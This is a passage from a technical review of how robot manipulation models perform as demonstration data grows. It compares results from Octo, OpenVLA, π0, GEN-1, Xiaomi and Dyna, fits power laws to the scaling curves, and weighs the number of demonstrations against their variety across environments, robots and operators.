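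Changing the design of the network mattered as much as changing the data. When Octo's developers kept all 25 datasets but replaced its diffusion output with a choice among 256 bins for each movement, as in RT-1, success fell from 83% to 18%. Having the model predict a single best guess instead gave 35%. RT-1's developers had found that bins beat a continuous output by 97% to 68% on known tasks, but their continuous output, unlike diffusion, allowed for only one likely movement at a time. A laboratory that chose the wrong output format could easily have blamed its data for the poor results.

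Octo also did well as a starting point for new tasks. Across six set-ups, with about 100 new demonstrations and 20 attempts each, the fine-tuned model averaged 72% success, while a policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations averaged 20%. This gap overstates the value of the data somewhat, because the policy trained from scratch used a different network. Ghosh and colleagues chose that network to help the policy, since Octo's own design overfitted on so few examples.

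The Octo paper also tested VC-1, an image network trained on 4,000 hours of first-person video and on ImageNet. It averaged 15%. This result may not show that robot data beats video, because the VC-1 policy produced a single best guess for each action, the method that had lowered Octo's score by 48 points in the earlier test.

More data did not give Octo new skills. On the WidowX, it succeeded in 85% of attempts at tasks from the training data, 80% with new objects, 40% in new surroundings, and 5% at skills missing from the WidowX recordings, such as tipping a cup on its side.

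### OpenVLA with and without robot data

*OpenVLA* has the cleanest test of robot pre-training in a VLA. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same 10 to 150 Franka arm demonstrations per task. One was OpenVLA, already trained on 970,000 demonstrations from the shared pool. The other was Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built on, which had not been trained on robot data. Both models had the same size and web training, so the difference between them comes from the 970,000 demonstrations.

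On six tabletop tasks, with 99 attempts per model, OpenVLA succeeded in 67% of attempts and the version without robot pre-training in 43%. On a seventh task, sweeping objects into a dustpan, they succeeded in 58% and 22%. OpenVLA's advantage on the tabletop tasks was about the same in familiar conditions (70% and 48%) as with new objects, tablecloths or positions (62% and 35%).

The gain varied widely between tasks. Robot pre-training raised success at moving a named object onto a plate from 8% to 75%, and at pouring corn into a pot from 10% to 50%. With or without it, success was 75% at knocking over a named object and 70% at putting a carrot in a bowl.

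For narrow jobs, a small policy with no pre-training often did better than a pre-trained one. Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations, poured the corn in all 10 attempts and put the carrot in the bowl in 9 of 10. It did much worse when several objects were on the table and the instruction named one, scoring 25% on the plate task. Pre-training on a million demonstrations therefore helped mainly when the robot had to interpret the instruction.

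Kim and colleagues also compared OpenVLA directly with earlier models, without fine-tuning any of them.

| Robot | Attempts per model | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | 170 | 18.5% | 20.0% | 50.6% | 70.6% |
| Google's robot | 60 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 78.3% | 85.0% |

OpenVLA beat RT-2-X with about an eighth of the parameters and nearly three times as many demonstrations, but the extra data may not fully explain the win because the WidowX comparison favored OpenVLA. Every Bridge demonstration began with a recorded action of zero movement, and models trained on these recordings tended to freeze. Kim and colleagues removed the faulty steps before training OpenVLA. They couldn't retrain RT-2-X, so they made it carry out its second most likely action instead, and they say this workaround probably left it below its best. On Google's own robot, the two models were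 4 successes apart out of 60, which is well within the margin of error.

The two models also used different image networks. Before the final training run, Kim and colleagues tried several vision-language models on the Bridge data alone and found that swapping one for another could change the success rate by 35 points on tasks where the robot had to choose the right object.

An intermediate version of OpenVLA gives a rough idea of how much the last datasets added to the training mixture helped. It was trained on Octo's narrower selection of datasets and had only one of the two image networks. It scored 71% on eight of the WidowX tasks, and the full model scored 76% on the same eight, calculated from the task-by-task results. With 80 attempts for each model, the gap is about the size of the statistical error, and the second image network could account for all of it.

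Adding varied data may not help much if the model doesn't learn it well. Kim and colleagues found that robots generally kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the training actions correctly, but its accuracy stayed low on the DROID recordings, which they dropped late in training. They did not compare success with and without DROID, so it is unknown whether the data helped or hurt.

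OpenVLA's scores are now mostly of historical interest. Its developers reported that its success rate was usually below 90% on the tasks they tried, and that it was too slow for robots like ALOHA. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) changed the network instead of adding pre-training data. One version produces continuous actions and uses the instruction to adjust the image networks directly, much as RT-1 had done.

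### What π0 and RDT-1B add

Black and colleagues trained a version of π0 that did not start from a vision-language model. Comparing it with the full model tests the value of web data, as RT-2's experiment did, but gives little evidence about the value of the 10,000 hours of robot recordings.

The amount of fine-tuning data π0 needed, from 5 to 100 hours or more per task, is better evidence of the value of those recordings. Five hours would hold 1,500 towel folds of 12 seconds each, far more than the 50 or 100 demonstrations used to train each of Zhao and colleagues' small policies. A hundred hours may be nearly a fifth of RT-1's whole dataset. The comparison isn't quite fair to π0, because its tasks were longer and its developers wanted fluent, dependable behaviour. But π0 clearly still needed task-specific data after pre-training. The main benefit of pre-training was to make jobs such as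 folding laundry from a hamper possible.

RDT-1B reports that its model learned new skills from one to five demonstrations and handled objects and scenes it hadn't seen. The one to five demonstrations are only those for the new task. The single demonstration of folding shorts, for example, was in addition to the 6,000 others used for fine-tuning and the million used for pre-training.

Measuring what the million recordings contributed requires comparing RDT-1B with a version trained only on the 6,000. This comparison tests whether recordings of mostly single-armed robots help a two-armed robot, but it can't show whether a tenth of the million would have worked as well.

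### Why the six models can't be ranked

Each team tested its own model on its own robots, chose its own tasks and decided what counted as success. RT-1's 97% on known kitchen tasks and OpenVLA's 71% on a WidowX measure different things, and OpenVLA is probably the better model despite its lower score. When RT-2's developers retested RT-1 on unfamiliar objects and rooms, it scored 32%.

The same task can give very different results in different tests. In its own paper, the smaller Octo put a carrot on a plate in 8 of 10 attempts and an eggplant in a pot in 9 of 10. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the larger Octo succeeded in 0 of 10 and 1 of 10 attempts at the same two instructions. Kim and colleagues used a carrot of a different shape and a paper pot, and they started the gripper some distance from the object, whereas in the training recordings from that sink it always started directly above.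 They say they made the tests harder on purpose and expected the older models to do worse.

A few head-to-head tests do exist:

- **RT-1 and RT-2**, on Google's robot and with identical robot data. This is the fairest comparison of the lot, and RT-2 won on unfamiliar situations by about two to one.
- **Octo and RT-1-X**, on three kinds of robot with 20 attempts each. Octo was 29 points ahead on average. It roughly matched RT-2-X on two of the robots, though the WidowX figure for RT-2-X came from an earlier paper.
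- **OpenVLA, Octo, RT-1-X and RT-2-X**, on two robots, as in the table above. Here RT-2-X was far ahead of Octo.

The Octo and OpenVLA papers report conflicting results for how Octo compares with RT-2-X, probably because their tests differed in difficulty. Octo kept up on familiar tasks but fell behind when the objects and instructions changed. In each of these tests, the team that built the newest model also designed the comparison. Liu and colleagues likewise report that RDT-1B outperformed existing methods on their own two-armed robot. π0 and RDT-1B appeared in the same month, and neither paper tests one against the other.

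### Returns on data

The experiments support a qualified case for more data. In RT-1's test, the last doubling of demonstrations added 23 points on generalisation and 26 on known tasks, so returns had not levelled off at 130,000. Octo was still improving when its mixture grew from 350,000 to 800,000 demonstrations. Robot pre-training added 24 points to OpenVLA after fine-tuning, even though the model was already well grounded in images and language.

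The same experiments suggest that the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of a dataset's value. Adding half a million simulated pick-ups did not change RT-1's performance on familiar tasks, while a few thousand demonstrations of rare tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Web pre-training, which adds no demonstrations, produced one of the largest gains in the table. Most of the gains were in recognising objects and following instructions. Other data seldom taught a robot movements that were missing from its own recordings, and RT-1's bin-picking is the only partial exception.

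The experiments leave three important quantities unmeasured. Above 130,000 demonstrations, no team varied the number while holding the variety fixed, so the results don't show whether a second million similar demonstrations would be worth collecting. No team varied robot data and web data together, which would have shown how many demonstrations a better vision-language model can replace. Finally, the teams tested most tasks with 5 to 20 attempts, too few to distinguish a robot that fails once in 20 attempts from one that fails once in 1,000, a difference that matters greatly in practical use.

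## Why expect robots to keep improving as demonstration data grows?

Since late 2025, several companies and laboratories have directly tested how much robots gain from larger datasets by training copies of one model on larger and larger portions of a dataset, a method called a data sweep. In unfamiliar conditions, performance has kept rising up to the largest amount tested, a million hours of recordings. The case for expecting more progress from more data rests on these sweeps and a comparison with language models.

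### The comparison with language models

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its training data, size and computation grow, so developers could predict how well a larger model would do before training it. That year the essayist Gwern, whom Potter quotes, described the broader scaling hypothesis that simple networks become more intelligent if they learn from enough varied experience. Potter also cites Epoch AI's count that the datasets used to train language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

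In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton made the related argument that general methods which exploit growing computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot learning to follow this pattern, first through large-scale imitation and then through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. As an early sign, Vedder points to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model that can control robots on basic tasks without further training. Its pre-training included first-person recordings of people and teleoperated robots.

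The comparison with language models is weakest on the supply of data. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, point out that people had already written the text that language models learn from, whereas robot data doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. They add that ten object positions, ten kinds of lighting and ten materials make 1,000 combinations, and data that covers each condition separately may miss most of them. Vedder thinks web text worked so well because nearly every new page contained something new. Another hour of recording in the same kitchen adds much less.

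In an interview with TMTPost (*对话Dyna Robotics*, October 2026), Jason Ma, a co-founder of the robot company Dyna Robotics, placed robotics between the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) in the amount of data it has. He was unsure that robots would have a sudden breakthrough like ChatGPT's, and noted that self-driving cars took a long time to get from good demonstrations to paying passengers.

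### The power law

Generalist AI, a company that builds robot models, brought the language-model formula to robots in November 2025 with Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. The formula is a power law:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$D$ is the amount of pre-training data, which Generalist counts in action trajectories. $L(D)$ is the model's action-prediction error on a set of tasks after fine-tuning on a fixed amount of data for those tasks. $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. $D_c$ sets the height of the curve, since the error equals 1 when $D = D_c$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the error falls as $D$ grows.

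Doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$, whatever the starting point. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, each doubling removes about 19% of the remaining error, and halving the error takes ten times the data. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a doubling removes about 7%, and halving the error takes roughly a thousand times the data. The curve never goes completely flat, but each further improvement takes more hours of demonstrations than the one before.

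The formula also lets the error fall towards zero, but the error on real data can't. Two people fold the same towel differently, and no model can predict for certain how a given person will fold it. Nie and colleagues proposed a similar law for a robot that accumulates reusable skills, and included a constant for the error that no amount of experience removes.

The law assumes that the extra data is new. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fitted a version of the law for limited robot data, in which each repeat of the same recordings helps less than the last, and its predictions closely matched the measured errors. If the same law applies to OpenVLA, which was trained for 27 passes through its data, the last pass improved the model much less than fresh recordings would have.

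### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Generalist pre-trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, recorded with wearable devices rather than robots. That is 27 times as much data as Physical Intelligence recorded for π0, and Generalist was collecting more than 10,000 new hours a week at the time.

Generalist found that its models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Octo had far fewer than 1 billion parameters and RDT-1B only slightly more, so if the finding carries over to other kinds of data, neither would have gained much from a far bigger dataset. When a small model stops improving, that therefore doesn't prove that more data wouldn't help a larger one.

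Generalist then took models pre-trained on different amounts of data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks. Prediction error fell on all 16 as the pre-training data grew. The company also compared the models on real robots in blind tests, where the testers didn't know which model they were running. Success rates rose with more pre-training even when fine-tuning used only 5.6 hours of task data, 1% of what was available. The best models, which reached 99% success on some tasks, needed both the full pre-training set and more than 550 hours of task data. The announcement's text doesn't give values for $D_c$ or $\alpha$, so outsiders can't use it to check the company's forecast of the error at a billion trajectories.

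In April 2026 Generalist AI announced GEN-1, which it pre-trained on more than half a million hours of data. Each result used about one hour of robot data for that task.

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns of results are good evidence for pre-training, because the model without it was otherwise a version of GEN-0. The step to GEN-1 is much weaker evidence for the effect of more data. Generalist roughly doubled its recordings between the two models, which under a power law with an exponent of 0.3 would have cut the failure rate from 36% to about 30%, but the rate fell to 1%. Most of that improvement probably came from Generalist's other changes. It changed the pre-training method, added reinforcement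 learning and human guidance, and altered how the model runs on the robot.

### Xiaomi's sweep on real robots

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (July 2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports a cleaner test. Its model learned from more than 100,000 hours that people recorded with handheld grippers, but limited computation restricted the test to about 20,000 of those hours. The team pre-trained copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of that subset, and included one copy with no action pre-training. Every copy then received the same post-training, mostly on recordings from Xiaomi's own robots.

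The robots had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The post-training data included these four tasks, but the test rooms and objects were new.

| Pre-training data | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

The first 2,500 hours of pre-training data doubled the success rate, and the last 10,000 added six percentage points. Success at putting away shoes rose most, from zero without pre-training to 75% with all 20,000 hours. The two smallest datasets were too small for the network, whose error on held-back recordings fell at first and then rose, a sign that it had begun to memorise the data.

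Xiaomi also trained models of three sizes on the same 20,000 hours. The success rate was 61% with 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. Prediction error varied less with model size than with the amount of data, so the team concluded that data was the main limit.

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports that success on 25 tasks rose steadily as real-world pre-training data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The trend was similar on each of three kinds of robot, so the gains are less likely to depend on a quirk of one machine.

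### How much data would 95% success take?

Xiaomi's numbers allow a rough calculation. The failure rate fell from 47% to 25% while the data grew eightfold. If failures follow a power law, the exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(47/25)}{\ln 8} \approx 0.30 .$$

A curve through the other two points gives a failure rate of 31% at 10,000 hours, close to the measured value. Cutting failures from 25% to 5% would take $5^{1/\alpha}$, or about 200, times as much data, which is about 4 million hours.

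| Pre-training data | Failure rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 20,000 hours | 25% |
| 100,000 hours | 15% |
| 4 million hours | 5% |
| 800 million hours | 1% |

This calculation is only an illustration. It applies the power law to failures, although Generalist fitted it to prediction error, and extends the curve 200 times beyond the largest dataset in the sweep. It also assumes that the new recordings would be as varied as the old ones, and that the model and its post-training would stay the same. Small measurement errors would change the result greatly. Reaching 5% failure would take about 1.1 million hours with an exponent of 0.4, but more than 60 million with an exponent of 0.2.

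The success rates are uncertain. If each one came from 100 attempts, the true value behind Xiaomi's 75% could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 83%. Some results may come from far fewer attempts. The rates for putting away shoes at the three model sizes were 58%, 75% and 92%, which match 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that tests of tens or hundreds of attempts give only a rough estimate of an exponent.

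Developers can also reduce failures without new data. On Xiaomi's curve, increasing the model from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters helped as much as training on about 1.8 times the data. Judging by GEN-1, reinforcement learning may help more. Vedder expects that imitation followed by supervised fine-tuning won't produce reliable robots, and notes that language-model developers now use most of their training computation for reinforcement learning. So the history of language models supports large datasets as a first stage, but it gives little reason to think that demonstrations alone will take a robot from 75% to 99% success.

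### A million hours of human video

The longest sweep used first-person video that people filmed while working. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced Dyna-2 in August and said that performance had improved with every added hour of human data, without a plateau. Dyna-2 is a world-action model, which learns to predict both how a scene will look next and how to move. Its pre-training included no robot data.

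gmagazine carried a summary of the company's technical report. Dyna trained the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours, and each larger set contained the smaller ones in the same proportions. The team measured how well each version predicted robot motions in 39 tasks without having seen any robot data. It then fine-tuned each version on up to 10 hours of robot data per task for 14 other tasks. The table shows the prediction error, the average score over the 14 tasks, and the results for two of them.

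| Human video | Error on robot data | Average score, 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox | Untwisting a bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1 million hours | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% |

The average more than doubled, a substantial gain from data that contains no robots. But most of the gain between 100,000 and 1 million hours came from a single task. If the average weights the 14 tasks equally, the lockbox contributed more than 6 of the 8 points, and the average for the other 13 rose only from about 48% to 50%. Scale may bring abilities suddenly, once a model is precise enough to fit a key into a lock, or one task out of 14 may have happened to go well. Only further tests can show which explanation is right.

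Dyna's press release reports a gain "from 20% to 80–90%" in high-precision manufacturing. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* traces this figure to one manufacturing task, whereas the average across 14 tasks reaches at most 53%.

Other experiments that varied the amount of human video have found gains mainly in unfamiliar conditions. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), success in familiar scenes stayed between 87% and 89% as the data grew from 100 to 50,000 hours. In unfamiliar scenes it rose from 49% to 73%, compared with 29% for a model without pre-training on human video. The familiar scenes had little room for improvement, so a laboratory that tested only in them could have concluded that 100 hours were enough. JD, the Chinese retailer, also reports no levelling off up to about 53,000 hours, according to topicqueue.

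Open-HumanWAM fits a different formula, $SR = a + b\log_{10}H$, where $SR$ is the success rate and $H$ the hours of video. Each tenfold increase in data adds a fixed number of percentage points, about nine in unfamiliar scenes. On that formula, 95% success would take roughly 14 million hours. A power law through the first and last of the same measurements has an exponent of about 0.1, and with it the same success rate would take hundreds of billions of hours. Both formulas fit the existing data reasonably well, but neither is safe to use far beyond it. The logarithmic one would eventually predict success rates above 100%.

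### Does lower prediction error mean a better robot?

Many of the smooth curves show action-prediction error, which often did not track real success in the Tsinghua-led team's tests. A model can get closer to the recorded motion on average and still miss the handle of a cup.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *UniWAM* (2026) pre-trains a model on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without an equal amount of human video, and reports that success on real robots rose as error fell. Xiaomi's error and success also improved together. When only the amount of data changes, error may be a fair guide to which model is better.

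Error on held-back human recordings is a poor guide to how much a robot improves. Across Dyna's whole sweep, that error fell by only 12%, while the average robot score rose from 20% to 53%. In another Dyna experiment, the team kept 50,000 hours of video with action labels and added 50,000 hours without them. Error on robot data fell by about two thirds, but error on human data rose slightly, so a developer who tracked only the human data would have rejected a useful dataset.

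Generalist also looks beyond average prediction error. It measures reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is low when the motions a model proposes are ones that people made. Generalist found that models with high prediction error but low reverse divergence could be better starting points for reinforcement learning. The survey *Physical AI* concludes that the field still has no dependable link between prediction error and success, and no exponent that holds across robots.

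### Who ran the tests

Most of the largest sweeps come from companies with a stake in the results. Generalist and Dyna sell robot systems and raise money on the promise of scale, and Xiaomi builds the models it tests. Dyna has released neither weights nor code, and it designed and scored its own robot tests, though 27 of its 39 prediction tasks come from a public dataset that others could use. Xiaomi released its model, training code and evaluation scripts, so outside laboratories can test the finished model, but repeating the sweep would also require the recordings and a lot of computation.

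Several groups with different data, robots and methods have found that performance improves with more demonstrations, and Generalist used blind testing, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the results. The general upward trend is fairly well supported, but the claims of smooth, predictable laws rest on few data points, and outsiders have repeated few of the tests.

### More data, but not the same data

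Almost all of the recent growth in demonstration data has come from sources other than robot teleoperation, which supplied most of the data for the six models. Generalist used wearable devices, Xiaomi handheld grippers and Dyna video of people. The RDT-1B team has also switched, collecting more than 10,000 hours with a handheld device for the model's successor, *RDT2*. According to O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, NVIDIA holds a million hours of recordings of people and has released a tenth of them. O'Shei estimates that teleoperated robots would need decades to produce as much.

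The sweeps are therefore stronger evidence for large datasets than for the way Google or Physical Intelligence built theirs. *HumanScale* (2026) compared pre-training on first-person video with pre-training on robot recordings, at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 hours, and concluded that the video can outperform the recordings. The comparison used prediction error, so the result needs confirming on robots.

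Robot data still has a role, possibly a large one. *UniWAM*'s sweep is direct evidence that more of it helps, at least up to 5,000 hours. Human video began to improve that model only once the training data reached 1,000 hours. Physical Intelligence likewise found that its models learned to use human video only after pre-training on enough varied robot data. Dyna's results conflict with this, since its model transferred to robots after pre-training on human video alone, which the company attributes to the model's video prediction. Even so, Dyna fine-tuned on robot recordings for each task. Xiaomi's post-training set includes more than 7,200 hours from its own robots, nearly three quarters of what Physical Intelligence recorded for all of π0.

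## Which matters more, the number of demonstrations or their variety?

Variety matters more when a robot has to work in unfamiliar environments or with unfamiliar objects. For a simple task, about 50 demonstrations in one environment are enough, and adding a second environment helps far more than recording another 50 in the first. Mixing robots or operators helps less reliably and can make performance worse. Tasks that need accuracy to a few millimetres can take many thousands of demonstrations, even in a familiar scene.

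The dataset-size sweeps of 2025 and 2026 can't separate the effects of the number and variety of demonstrations, because a larger slice of a dataset usually contains more environments as well as more hours. Separating them requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

### Environments, objects and repetitions

The Tsinghua-led study *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* is the most thorough experiment of this kind. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and trained a separate policy for each task. In Pour Water, the robot picks up a bottle, pours into a mug and puts the bottle on a red coaster. In Mouse Arrangement, it places a computer mouse facing forward on a mouse pad, sometimes after pushing it straight. Testers gave up to 3 points for each step and divided the total by the maximum, so a perfect run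 scores 1.

For each task, the team built three datasets with about 120 demonstrations per item:

- 32 objects in one environment
- one object in 32 environments
- 32 environments, each with its own object (32 "environment-object pairs")

It then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the items, using from about 3% to all of the recordings. Every policy made 40 attempts with objects or environments not in its training data.

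Policies generalized more easily to new objects than to new environments. With 8 training objects, the score on unseen objects passed 0.8 in both tasks, and with 32 it passed 0.9. Scores rose more slowly as the number of training environments increased. Adding demonstrations helped only up to a point, which came soonest when environments and objects varied together. With 32 environment-object pairs, a policy trained on a quarter of the demonstrations, fewer than 30 per pair, did about as well as one trained on all of them.

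Performance levelled off at 400 demonstrations for 8 environment-object pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, which is 50 per pair in each case. In a larger dataset, with 16 environments and four objects in each, increasing the number of demonstrations from 800 to 6,400 did not clearly improve performance.

That larger dataset also shows whether it pays to bring several objects to each place. These are the Pour Water scores in unseen environments with unseen objects:

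| Training environments | One object in each | Four objects in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The right-hand column has four times as many demonstrations as the left. The extra objects and demonstrations helped a lot when the data came from one or two environments, but made no difference when it came from 16. The team therefore recommends collecting data in as many environments as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each.

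It tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data for both in one afternoon. With 32 pairs per task, the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of 40 attempts in new environments with new objects. The success rates for Pour Water and Mouse Arrangement were 85% and 92.5%. The standard deviation between environments was 10 to 19 percentage points.

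These results also depend on data that contains no robots, because the policies used DINOv2, an image network that Meta had trained on a large collection of photographs. On Pour Water, a policy with this network scored 0.90, compared with 0.66 for a smaller pretrained version and 0.03 for the same network started from random weights. Fifty demonstrations per environment are enough for a policy that can already recognise a bottle against an unfamiliar background.

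### What a near-perfect score would take

The team fitted a power law to the gap between each policy's score and the perfect score of 1. In the table, $x$ is the number of training objects, environments or pairs.

| Task | New objects | New environments | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Water | $0.825\,x^{-0.703}$ | $1.180\,x^{-0.844}$ | $1.068\,x^{-0.579}$ |
| Mouse Arrangement | $0.826\,x^{-0.697}$ | $0.827\,x^{-0.466}$ | $1.263\,x^{-0.683}$ |

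For Mouse Arrangement with both new, each doubling of the pairs removes about 38% of the remaining gap. To reach a score of 0.99, the gap has to fall to 0.01:

$$0.01 = 1.263\,x^{-0.683} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 126.3^{\,1/0.683} \approx 1{,}190 .$$

The paper's figure is 1,191 pairs. At 50 demonstrations each, that is about 60,000 demonstrations for one task, nearly half the number RT-1 used for 744 instructions. Collecting them would also require 1,191 places and 1,191 different computer mice.

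The study supports both sides of the argument about large datasets. A laboratory can get a simple task to about 90% success in new places with 1,600 demonstrations, roughly 1% of RT-1's total. Near-perfect performance appears to take tens of thousands more, even when the team makes each recording as useful as possible.

The 60,000 is a rough estimate that the team did not test. It comes from a curve fitted to six points, with the weakest correlation (0.942) of the six fits. The curve also seems to overestimate the gap at its upper end. It predicts a gap of 0.118 at 32 pairs, but the 32-pair policy in the team's final test had a gap of only 0.067. A curve with the same slope that starts from the measured value reaches 0.99 at about 520 pairs, or 26,000 demonstrations. The estimate could also be too low. The team left out a term for errors that no amount of data removes, because six points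 could not support another constant. If those errors alone exceed 0.01, no number of environments is enough to reach 0.99.

### From one task to a household robot

The Tsinghua-led team studied single-task policies. Black and colleagues ran a comparable test on π0.5, their general model for housework. They pre-trained it on data from other robots, then fine-tuned copies on recordings of wheeled robots in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. They set the training length so that every copy used the same number of distinct samples and only the variety of locations differed.

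The tests took place in mock homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and made a bed, earning points for each step. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes. In a second test, the robot had to pick out one named object from five. Success also rose steadily with more locations, though more slowly for kinds of object missing from the training data.

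But 104 locations were not enough without the rest of the training data. Models trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings, or only on data from the test homes, did significantly worse. The location test therefore measures what variety adds to a model that has already learned from many other sources.

### Which kinds of variety help?

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, studied which differences between demonstrations are useful. They drew three samples from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million demonstrations that the robot maker AgiBot recorded on a single type of two-armed robot. Each sample was a tenth of the collection. They pre-trained a copy of the same model on each sample, then fine-tuned all three copies on the same data for four tasks: wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich.

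| Pre-training sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| The tenth of the tasks closest to the four test tasks | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The third sample did best, although only about 59% of its recordings contained the skills that the test tasks needed, compared with 71% of the second sample. When the researchers added visual distractions or changed the objects and surroundings, a narrow range of scenes lowered performance by 0.13 points and a narrow range of tasks lowered it by 0.08 to 0.09. Variety also mattered more than quantity in RT-1's test of task count against data size.

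More of this varied data helped, but slowly. The average score was 0.28 without pre-training, 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. Shi and colleagues fitted the remaining gap as $1.24\,x^{-0.08}$, where $x$ is the number of demonstrations. Under that formula, doubling the data removes about 5% of the gap, and halving the gap takes nearly 6,000 times as much data. The exponent isn't directly comparable with the 0.683 for Mouse Arrangement, which counts new environment-object pairs for a single task. Progress was plausibly slow because the larger samples came from the same 217 tasks and hundred or so scenes, so much of the extra data was repetition.

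The benefit of variety is less clear for video of people. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) review earlier work on this question. They work for Hub Labs, which publishes a video dataset designed for variety, so they have an interest in the answer, but they report evidence on both sides. In a test with DROID, training on a subset with fewer scenes gave worse results in unfamiliar conditions than training on a subset of the same size with more scenes. But Long and colleagues trained on a fixed budget of 200,000 clips of human video and saw no consistent gain from more varied scenes, objects or interactions. In the same study, adding raw video to robot data made the policy worse than using robot data alone, while adding only the quarter of the video with a steady camera and visible hands made it better. The differences were only one or two percentage points, but they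 show that a subset can be more useful than the full set.

### Data from other robots

The variety that Octo, OpenVLA and RDT-1B depended on most came from pooling data across different robots. Recordings from one robot can lower another robot's performance, which researchers call negative transfer. In the evidence so far, they more often improve it, but the gains are uneven.

When Black and colleagues trained π0.5 without the recordings made by other robots, performance fell significantly. Leaving out the recordings from either other robots in homes or laboratory robots hurt performance, and leaving out both hurt it more. According to the survey *Physical AI*, RT-1-X, trained on the shared pool, beat the original method on four of five robots with small datasets. It did not beat an RT-1 trained on the robot's own data where that data was plentiful. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that one model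 trained on several robots together did not perform significantly worse than models trained on each dataset separately.

Data from another robot is less useful than data from the robot that will do the task. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), researchers recorded 400 demonstrations (about seven and a half hours) of clearing a table on a UR5 arm and tested the trained model on a different arm, an ARX. The UR5 data improved on the baseline but did not match demonstrations from the ARX.

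The clearest case of negative transfer comes from walking robots. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), models learned from recorded behaviour through reinforcement learning, without making their own attempts. Four-legged robots, which supplied most of the data, gained from joint training. Two-legged robots did much worse than when they trained alone if the data contained many poor recordings, but joint training did no harm with expert recordings. The method differs from behaviour cloning, so the result may not carry over to robot arms, but it suggests that the effect of mixing robot bodies depends on data quality.

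Shi and colleagues tested whether a model needs several robots in its pre-training data by comparing the released RDT-1B with the same network pre-trained only on AgiBot's robot. They fine-tuned both for robots that were not in the AgiBot data. On a simulated single arm, RDT-1B did slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two were level at 250, and the one-robot model did better with more. On a real two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations for most tasks, the one-robot model scored higher on four of five tasks and averaged 0.43 against RDT-1B's 0.38. The exception was folding shorts, where RDT-1B scored 0.65 and the one-robot model 0.48.

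The gap of 0.05 between the averages is about as large as its statistical error, since their standard errors are 0.04 and 0.03. The AgiBot recordings also come from a two-armed robot, and two of the three test platforms have two arms, whereas RDT-1B's public data is mostly from single arms. Shi and colleagues claim only that good, consistent data from one robot can be enough and that pooling data from many robots is optional. Even that claim weakens the case for projects that set out to collect data from as many robots as possible. Shi and colleagues also cite OpenVLA as a model that improved after its developers removed the DROID dataset, but those developers never tested whether it did.

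### Data from different operators

People differ in skill and speed, and a policy that copies them has to handle those differences. Amirian and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a policy trained on 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed ability succeeded less often than one trained on 200 from a single experienced operator.

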